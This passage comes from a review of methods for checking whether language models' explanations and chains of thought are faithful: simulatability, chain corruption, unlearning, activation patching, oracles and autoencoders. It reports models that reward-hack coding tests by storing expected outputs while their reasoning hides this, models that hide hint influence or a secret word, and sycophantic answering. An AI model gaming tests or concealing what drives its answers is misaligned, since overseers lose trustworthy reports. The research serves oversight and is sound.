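| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not reliably better. The subject mattered more than model size. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made it harder to predict than no explanation did.

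The last column counts explanations with which all five predictors were wrong, as with GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures. The name "highly misleading" is a little strong, because the predictors might all have been wrong without the explanation too. These failures weren't concentrated on the features that a model might be expected to conceal. In the income data, they were no more common when the two records differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, the failure rate was 1.83 times as high when the records differed in radiation therapy.

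Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model's answers can vary between runs. If a model answers "yes" to a question on 80% of runs, even the best prediction, "yes", will be wrong on the other 20%. The researchers ran two models many times and calculated the gain for a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer to each question. This maximum gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

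The measure also gives no credit for admitting to randomness. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice.

### How much depends on the predictor

Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which expect the model to change its answer too often. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictor gpt-oss-20b expected a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. A single sentence saying that the model usually keeps its answer might have had some of the same effect.

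Stronger predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations helped them less. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, closing 34% of the gap to 100%. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, closing 23%. The averages may therefore overstate how much a capable reader learns from the explanations. The ranking of the 18 models depends less on the choice of predictor, since all five largely agreed on it.

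Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem with language models as simulators, which is that they can score well without seeing an explanation. Their simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, for example one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Half of the test items were examples the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, because they were doing the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

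Adding explanations changed few of these predictions. One method's explanation for "dentist" listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's listed academic words such as "Professor", but both methods had the same average score of 0.712. The researchers also tried replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", to force simulators to use the explanations. The top-scoring explanation then simply gave the hidden name of the class, which was another form of leakage.

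Mayne and colleagues subtract a baseline, which keeps the predictor's own skill at the task from counting as a gain. Even so, a gain near zero may mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor ignored it. A clearly negative gain is stronger evidence against the explanations, because the predictor must have used them for its predictions to get worse.

Negative gains appear where researchers have reason to expect them. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, selected questions on which a planted hint had changed the model's answer, usually without the explanation mentioning the hint. The gain was −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.190 for Gemma-4-12B, though only the Gemma result was clearly below zero. The researchers then removed the hidden influence by deleting from each question whatever the explanation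 had not credited, and asked the model again. The gains rose to 0.211 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemma.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A sensible explanation of heart disease might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same question. Both models had to have given the same answer, since otherwise the replacement would have supported a different one. They also excluded predictors related to either model. The table shows the gains for the three strongest models in each family, with 95% intervals for the difference in percentage points.

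| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Borrowed explanations kept about 88 to 95% of the gain, even though their writers were explaining their own answers and had no information about the model being predicted. This is direct evidence that an explanation can help to predict a model that didn't write it.

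This result is weaker evidence that the borrowed explanations are true of the model. Models that learned from similar data may well judge heart patients by the same criteria, in which case one model's reasons are also the other's. But an explanation could also help by reminding the predictor which symptoms matter, or by making it less likely to predict that the answer will change. Testing a borrowed explanation that supports the same verdict with a different reason would help to separate these possibilities. If it helped just as much, the particular reason given would make little difference to the prediction.

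The small advantage of self-explanations is statistically solid, and one example suggests where it comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited a low salary and a junior position, among other things. The models then made different predictions about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

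Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack. Their summary of the paper allows that a model might observe its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. Reading back written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had one. Their advantage was the smallest of the five, however, and fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included every Gemma 3 model.

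This result could also arise without self-knowledge. Weights that make a model emphasise length of service when it judges an employee may also make it do so when it writes about that employee. The study also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and explanations that came first could have influenced the answers.

The paper also concludes that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Swapping in other models' explanations doesn't establish this, because those models never studied the inputs and outputs. A stronger test would use explanations from another model that had first read several hundred of the original model's past answers.

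A second swap experiment comes from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a predictor then guessed each model's answer to another question on the same passage. Llama's chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct guesses by 24.0 percentage points when the predictor was guessing Llama's answers, but by an average of 18.2 points when it was guessing the other two models' answers.

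The other two models' own chains of thought raised accuracy by 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3. Llama's chains were therefore about 90% as useful for predicting those two models as the models' own chains, which is close to what Mayne and colleagues found. The advantage described above looks larger, but it compares results for different target models.

Hong and Roth also tested explanations made from a fixed template rather than written by a model. They used an attribution method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer, then inserted it into the template, which stated that the model mainly relied on that sentence. The table compares the results.

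| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct guesses, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution evidence rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A mechanically assembled attribution sentence was several times as useful for predicting the model as the model's own post-hoc explanation, but rewording it to read more smoothly removed most of the benefit. So synthetic text can help to predict a model without sounding like it.

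Chains of thought succeeded partly because of the task. One chain helped by pointing out that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which also settled the follow-up question of when that office was founded. On the patient and employee records, however, Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models show to users helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought, which were more than five times as long.

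### When people make the predictions

Language models may not be a good substitute for human readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two on yes/no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 points for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess when the information seemed insufficient, so part of the rise may come from guessing more often.

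The 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% when they read GPT-4's explanations. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct ones, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence in their answers, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' notes help to explain this. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied to the new question, and badly when it offered a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used the comparison to infer how the model would judge police officers. Hong and Roth state that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal decision process.

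The results also depended on the follow-up questions. Human accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up question contained extra background facts, and fell by two points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. The language model's guesses matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with one kind of reader may not hold for the other.

### Training models to be easier to predict

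If explanations that support good predictions are more faithful, developers could train models to write them. Hase and Potts tried this with models of up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A simulator read a model's chain of thought for one question and predicted its answer to a related one. When the prediction was wrong, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its chain so that the simulator would succeed. The researchers then trained the model towards the successful chains and away from the failed ones.

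Training the model worked well in one setting, where the original question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, that the related question left out. On one dataset, before training, the simulator detected the cue's influence in 12% of the cases where it existed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, a trained model argued that it was, then wrote that it would "align with your perspective" and answered no.

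The low rate of false alarms suggests that the models hadn't simply learned to report every cue as an influence. The improvement carried over to kinds of cue that they had not met in training, but hardly at all to cues that argued against an option. On a scale that combines detections and false alarms, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The models seem to have learned to report one sort of influence rather than to describe their reasons in general.

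When the related questions were more varied, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose just as much for a simulator that saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. The training had made the model's answers more consistent and therefore easier to predict, without making the chains of thought more informative. A developer who looked only at accuracy with explanations would have mistaken this gain for an improvement in faithfulness.

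### Predicting without describing the cause

The main objection to all these measures is that an explanation can help to predict what a model does without describing why the model does it, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1.

Correlated features create a similar problem. Suppose a model's predictions about heart patients depend on age, but its explanations cite cholesterol. If older patients in the data usually have higher cholesterol, an observer who believes the explanations will often predict the model's output correctly even though the explanations are wrong. Test questions drawn from real records are natural, but they preserve these correlations.

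Mayne and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria the model uses to decide. They compare an explanation to the simple models that LIME fits to a complicated one, which researchers also judge by how well they predict the complicated model's outputs. On this view, someone who can reliably predict how the model will treat similar patients has learned what it bases its decisions on.

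The reply is convincing for claims about which input features matter, provided that the test questions distinguish between the candidate explanations. If two patients differ only in age and the model gives them different verdicts, an observer who trusts the cholesterol explanation will wrongly predict the same verdict for both. Pairs that differ in two features are less decisive. An experimenter who suspects a particular proxy can add pairs in which the proxy stays fixed while the other feature changes.

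The choice of questions also determines which omissions the test detects. Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain of thought can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a cue that influenced it. This omission lowers the score only when some test questions lack the cue and the model answers them differently.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which describe its process perfectly but which nobody can read. A correct but technical account of a model's reasoning might score badly partly because its readers couldn't understand it.

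The reply doesn't hold for claims about the steps inside the model. Two explanations that lead every observer to the same predictions have the same gain, however different the processes they describe. We need evidence from inside the model to tell that Claude adds numbers using parallel paths rather than by carrying the 1.

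## Altering the explanation or the model's internals

Researchers can study the steps between a question and an answer by interfering with them. The chain of thought is the easiest step to reach, because an experimenter can edit it before the model answers. Interfering with activations or weights requires access to the model itself.

### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chains of a model with 175 billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets after writing about four sentences of reasoning. They used four tests:

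| Test | What the researchers do | Result that counts towards faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The answer differs from the one given after the full chain |
| Adding mistakes | Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |
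| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with dots | Accuracy does not rise (in later versions of the test, the answer changes) |

Each test checks for a different fault. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, cutting the chain short should not change the answer. Paraphrasing the chain would remove any information hidden in the model's choice of words. Replacing the chain with dots shows whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to compute with. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of the last two faults, since accuracy was about the same with paraphrased chains and the dots didn't raise it.

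In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model multiplied the figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When another model changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the calculation came to 6%, which was not among the options, and the first model chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written calculation.

In the early answering test, the researchers cut each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model already gave the answer it gave with the full chain. They reported the area over the resulting curve, which is 0 if cutting the chain never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 for algebra problems and 0.02 for easy school science questions. Without a chain of thought, the model got 28% of the algebra problems and 96% of the science questions right, so it needed written reasoning much less for the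 science questions.

How much a chain improves accuracy doesn't fully explain how much the model's answer depends on it. On a set of logic questions, the area was 0.26 although the chains raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On seven of the eight datasets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But as nostalgebraist argued, a chain can be accurate even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

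As with inserted words, a pass-or-fail result hides the size of the effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, follow Zaman and Srivastava in using the drop in the answer's probability instead:

score = z − z′

Here z is the probability of the original answer, relative to the other options, with the chain intact, and z′ is the same probability after the corruption. Suppose a model gives option (D) a probability of 0.90 with its chain and 0.60 when dots replace the chain. The score is 0.30, even though the answer is still (D) and the chain would count as unfaithful under the pass-or-fail version. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the corruption made the model more confident in its original answer. For paraphrasing, the best score is zero.

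### Why dependence is not description

If altering the explanation changes the answer, the model used the text it was given. Suppose Claude writes out the school method for 36 + 59 and an experimenter changes "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16". If Claude then answers 96, it has followed the altered text. But it may not have reached its original answer of 95 by carrying the 1. It may have worked out the sum by parallel paths and written the school method alongside.

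*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with editing a chain of thought. Inserting a mistake may lead the model to follow the text instead of its own reasoning. If a sentence is deleted, the model may recover the missing fact from its weights and give the same answer, even if it relied on that fact. Resampling the chain avoids some of the oddities of edited text, but the model can still recover a missing fact.

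A test can also measure little more than how readily edits change a model's answers. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the four tests on 11 models, including GPT-2, an early and much weaker model. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2 scored 0% on the tests for early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens, and 100% on the paraphrasing test. The edits hardly ever changed its answers, and an unchanged answer fails the first three tests but passes the paraphrasing test.

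Some direct evidence suggests that a model can depend more on its chain of thought without being more open in it about what influenced the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two reasoning models questions with hints and kept the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The researchers then blocked each model from using its chain when it answered and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. The change was smaller for Qwen, so ranking the models by dependence would have put the less open one first. Two models are a small sample, and acknowledging a hint is a disputed standard of faithfulness, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger change means a better explanation.

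Jia and colleagues therefore treat dependence, which they call necessity, as one of three requirements. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

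H is entropy, and I measures how much the prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty. A hint that influences the answer but leaves no trace in the chain violates completeness. But a chain that ends with "so the answer is (B)" can meet the first two requirements just by stating the answer, whatever reasons precede it. This is the leakage problem that Hase and colleagues found when observers predicted a model's answer from its explanation.

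### Comparing the sources of the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument about self-consistency applies to all these tests and to those that edit the input. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models that behave normally while hiding something else. A model could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. In both cases, comparing outputs would give the wrong idea of the model's internals.

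Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edited questions or corrupted chains. It starts with the Shapley values φ of the input tokens, first for the answer and then for each token of the explanation. To make the two comparable, it turns each value into a share:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

CC-SHAP averages the shares over all the tokens of the explanation, which leaves one list of shares for the answer and one for the explanation. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and −1 when they are opposed.

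Suppose age, chest pain and cholesterol have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a diagnosis. If their shares in the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they are instead 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, CC-SHAP is 0.46. The method works for post-hoc explanations as well as chains of thought, and nobody has to judge whether the explanation mentions something. It takes about four minutes per example, even though it only estimates the Shapley values. For an input of 100 tokens, it uses 201 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible masked versions.

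On three of the five tasks, average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no trend with model size. The other tests gave widely different results. For the smallest Llama 2 base model, the share of explanations rated faithful on the sentence-pair task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that the argument about self-consistency also applies to CC-SHAP, which they regard as a measure of self-consistency that gets closer to the model's workings. But CC-SHAP computes Shapley values from the model's output probabilities when parts of the input are masked, so it doesn't examine the model's activations or weights.

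It also takes no account of what the explanation says. Suppose a patient's age determined the model's diagnosis, but the model writes, "The patient's age played no part." The age in the profile may well have contributed heavily to both the diagnosis and this sentence, so the false explanation could score high. A true explanation could score low if most of it describes symptoms that the model considered and set aside. Parcalabescu and Frank call similar contributions a necessary condition for faithfulness, but such a true explanation would be an exception.

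### Patching activations

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, keep the comparison between answer and explanation but replace Shapley values with measurements from inside the model. They use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the original input and store its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that the right answer changes, and run the model again.
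3. Repeat the second run with one stored activation copied in, at a chosen layer and token.
4. Record how far the copy raises the probability of the original output.

Yeo and colleagues' Causal Faithfulness measures how similarly a model's activations affect its answer and its explanation. Suppose a model gives "heart disease" a probability of 0.9 for a 70-year-old and 0.2 when the age is changed to 40. If copying one activation from the first run into the second raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, that activation has an effect of 0.4. Repeating this for every layer and every token from the changed words onwards produces a grid of effects. One grid is made for the answer and another for the explanation, with the explanation's effects averaged over its tokens. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids.

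Other researchers have often made the second run by adding random noise to the words. When the task was to identify which of two statements is illogical, noise made the model give both answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. Replacing words swapped the probabilities, which suggests that the model processed the altered input as an ordinary question.

Yeo and colleagues also argue that the masked inputs behind Shapley values are out-of-distribution. They counted how often each method gave the replaced words more importance than the rest of the statement. When the model judged the logical version, Shapley values did so in 12% of cases and activation patching in nearly 95%. But this test favours patching, because the two runs that patching compares differ only in the replaced words. Restoring the activations at those words is bound to recover much of the original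 answer, while restoring most others does little.

The researchers tested base and chat versions of three Gemma 2 models on three tasks, using 100 examples per task. The chat version had a higher Causal Faithfulness score in all nine comparisons. On the task with illogical statements, for example, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.40 for the 9-billion-parameter model. The CC-SHAP score rose in only five comparisons and fell in all three for the largest model. The base models saw three worked examples before each question and the chat models saw none, so the prompts may account for part of the difference.

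Their CC-SHAP scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, far above most of the scores Parcalabescu and Frank reported. The models differed, and details of the calculation may have too, so a CC-SHAP score is hard to interpret outside the experiment it came from.

Causal Faithfulness uses the model's internals, but it compares where two outputs come from without checking what the explanation claims. Claude could rely on the same activations when it adds 36 and 59 and when it describes carrying the 1. The grids would then match even though the description was wrong. To test the description, researchers have to link a particular claim to something in the model and then change it.

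### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek and colleagues do this by making the model forget what a sentence says. Their method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), works as follows:

1. The model answers a question twice, once after a chain of thought and once directly. The researchers keep the question if the answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model to make its content words less likely. A penalty keeps the copy's behaviour on other text close to the original.
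4. The copy answers the question directly, without writing a chain.

The chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. A softer score measures how much unlearning each sentence lowers the probability of the original answer. The unlearned copy of the model answers without a chain, so it has no altered text to follow. If the unlearning worked, it also can't recover the fact from its weights.

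Unlearning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers ran several checks on four models and four datasets. On average, the retraining lowered the probability of the targeted sentence by 19 to 72%. The retrained copies gave the same answers as the original to at least 95% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

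FUR rated between 22% and 71% of the chains faithful, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, it rated more chains faithful than the adding-mistakes test did. When both the direct answer and the answer after reasoning changed, the researchers had a language model compare the new chain with the old one. The new chain supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset.

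Unlearning a sentence may leave the answer unchanged because the explanation is unfaithful, because the unlearning failed, or because the model had a second sufficient reason, as with the film review containing both "superb" and "excellent". Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The percentages could also be too high. Some sentences in a chain state the answer outright, and making one less likely may directly lower the probability of the answer, whether or not the reasoning was faithful. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935) and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger retraining could also disrupt the model's knowledge of the whole topic, and checking other questions doesn't rule this out. A stricter control would be to unlearn a sentence on the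 same topic that offers no reason for the answer.

People could not reliably identify the important sentences by reading them. For a sample of 100 questions, participants rated how well a sentence supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the softer score, rising to 0.27 without the sentences whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

The model need not have written the sentence, so an experimenter could also apply the procedure to a synthetic explanation. However, the sentence has to state information that can be removed from the model. The method suits facts better than arithmetic, because suppressing a number or an operator may disrupt many unrelated calculations.

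Zaman and Srivastava used FUR and the filler-token test to recheck chains of thought that had been judged unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint. For Llama models, FUR generally passed more of these chains than the filler-token test did. The filler-token test passed more than 20% of them in many settings, and up to 60%. A Gemma model did comparatively well on the filler-token test and badly on FUR. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure fully captures faithfulness.

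Some of this disagreement comes from how the two tests work. FUR only uses questions that the model answers the same way with and without its chain. A chain fails the filler-token test if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, so chains eligible for FUR will usually fail.

Passing either test doesn't excuse the missing hint, because a chain can carry a hint's influence without revealing it, as in "nudged reasoning".

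### Training a model to score well

If the measures reflected one underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They had three models write several chains for each question, scored the chains with one measure, and trained each model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They then scored the trained models on that measure and the others, which included the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP and a version of FUR.

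| Trained on | Scored on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | FUR | 40 of 48 |
| FUR | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| A corruption test | Another corruption test | 96 of 144 |

About half the scores would rise by chance, so the two-thirds in the last row is only modest evidence of a common property. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model scores well on paraphrasing by ignoring changes, but on the other corruption tests by reacting to them.

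The gains were also small. Training with pairs of chains raised scores by an average of 0.020, and imitating the best chains raised them by 0.013. Adding together the changes from two separately trained models had a much larger effect. For a Llama model, adding the changes from training on early answering and training on filler tokens raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, while neither kind of training alone raised it above 0.17. The paraphrasing score moved further from zero.

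When asked for a good way to improve health, one model chose a spa trip but wrote that such trips might not improve general health. After training, it made the same choice and argued that rest is good for health. The researchers found that most score gains shared across the corruption tests came from this kind of agreement between reasoning and answer. The new reasoning is more coherent, but that doesn't establish that it describes the model's process better. Sun and colleagues study only how the measures change together and don't claim that the measures are valid.

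In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. They then measured the correlation between influence and mentions, as Siegel and colleagues had done earlier, using datasets balanced between insertions that changed the answer and those that did not.

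Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset that the model had not trained on. The researchers checked that the models weren't simply copying the question or writing very short explanations. Training on one kind of insertion did little to help with another. A Llama model trained on random insertions got somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help it with random insertions. For a Qwen model, training on either kind did not help with the other.

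The researchers also trained models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these predictions and the true effects rose above 0.66, but the models still failed to mention the influential phrases when they explained their answers. The models might have made these predictions by learning which phrases usually change answers, without any access to their own reasoning.

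Training can also raise the reward by changing the model's answers, not just its explanations, because the reward depends on whether the answer agrees with the explanation's mention of the phrase. The reward counts only whether the phrase appears, so it can miss an explanation that mentions it but misstates how the phrase mattered.

Jia and colleagues changed how the model learns from the reward, without changing the reward itself. In ordinary training, a model can learn to go straight from the prompt to the answer. Their interventions weaken this shortcut, for example by letting only the chain-of-thought tokens directly shape the weight update. They tested the interventions on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow wrong hints while rarely mentioning the hinted number in its chain of thought. All the interventions made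 the model mention the number more often, and the one that used only the chain-of-thought tokens also made it more accurate on questions with wrong hints.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. Their pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but stayed around 32% on hidden ones. After ordinary training, their chains of thought almost never revealed the cheating. Three of the four interventions made the chains reveal it much more often, but the models kept cheating.

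The researchers then trained a model on mathematics without any hints and added wrong hints afterwards. Learning only from the chain did not change how often the model followed the hints, but about 90% of the chains that led to a hinted answer now contained some trace of the hint. Some of these traces may be weak evidence of disclosure. In the arithmetic experiment, a chain counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, and a chain that arrives at that number will contain it even if the model never states where the number came from.

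Jia and colleagues did check whether those numbers affected the answer. They changed the hinted value in either the prompt or the chain and compared how much each change moved the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the greater effect. With three of the interventions, the chain had about as much effect as the prompt or more, so the number written in the chain had come to help determine the answer.

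## Checking explanations decoded from a model's activations

Much of what determines a model's answer never appears in its chain of thought. Explanations decoded from the model's activations can reveal some of it, and they don't depend on the model's willingness or ability to explain itself. But a language model writes these explanations, so they can be wrong even when they are fluent.

### Asking an oracle

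Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The researcher runs the target model (the one under study) on some text and saves its activations at one layer. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt made up of a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, a program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at one of the placeholders:

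h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the oracle receives a vector with the direction of v and the length of the oracle's own activation. It does not receive the target model's input text.

Researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. The tasks were to answer questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, answer yes/no questions about a text, or give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The researchers could supply the right answers because they had the text, but an auditor would want to use an oracle to learn things the text doesn't contain.

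Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Their oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the next-best technique that used the model's internals. They warn that oracles often answer even when they have little evidence.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to tell an oracle's correct answers from its wrong ones. Their four oracles found the secret word in 17% to 65% of samples. The oracles' stated confidence didn't help. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both its correct answer and its wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times was more useful, because the correct answer came up in 75% of the repeats and the wrong one in only 10%. Scoring each of 20 candidate words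 worked better still, but this requires a list of candidates, which an auditor seldom has.

The question can also mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names. They suspect that a question gives an oracle material for a plausible answer.

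### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Its verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and its reconstructor turns z into a rebuilt activation R(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

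FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A high FVE means that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to recover most of what distinguishes one activation from another. The description may still be false or unintelligible to a person. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalizing it for moving too far from that style. They had prompted Opus to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, so the verbalizer learned to write about a model's processing from another model's guesses.

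As the FVE rose, the descriptions improved on five tests with known answers. Some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly.

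The descriptions have helped researchers investigate models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its decoded descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which an automated auditor investigated a model with an implanted hidden motive. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

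The descriptions also contained many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims about the input and check them against the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and most false details were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

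Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. The error rates apply only to claims about the text. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check and may be wrong more often.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

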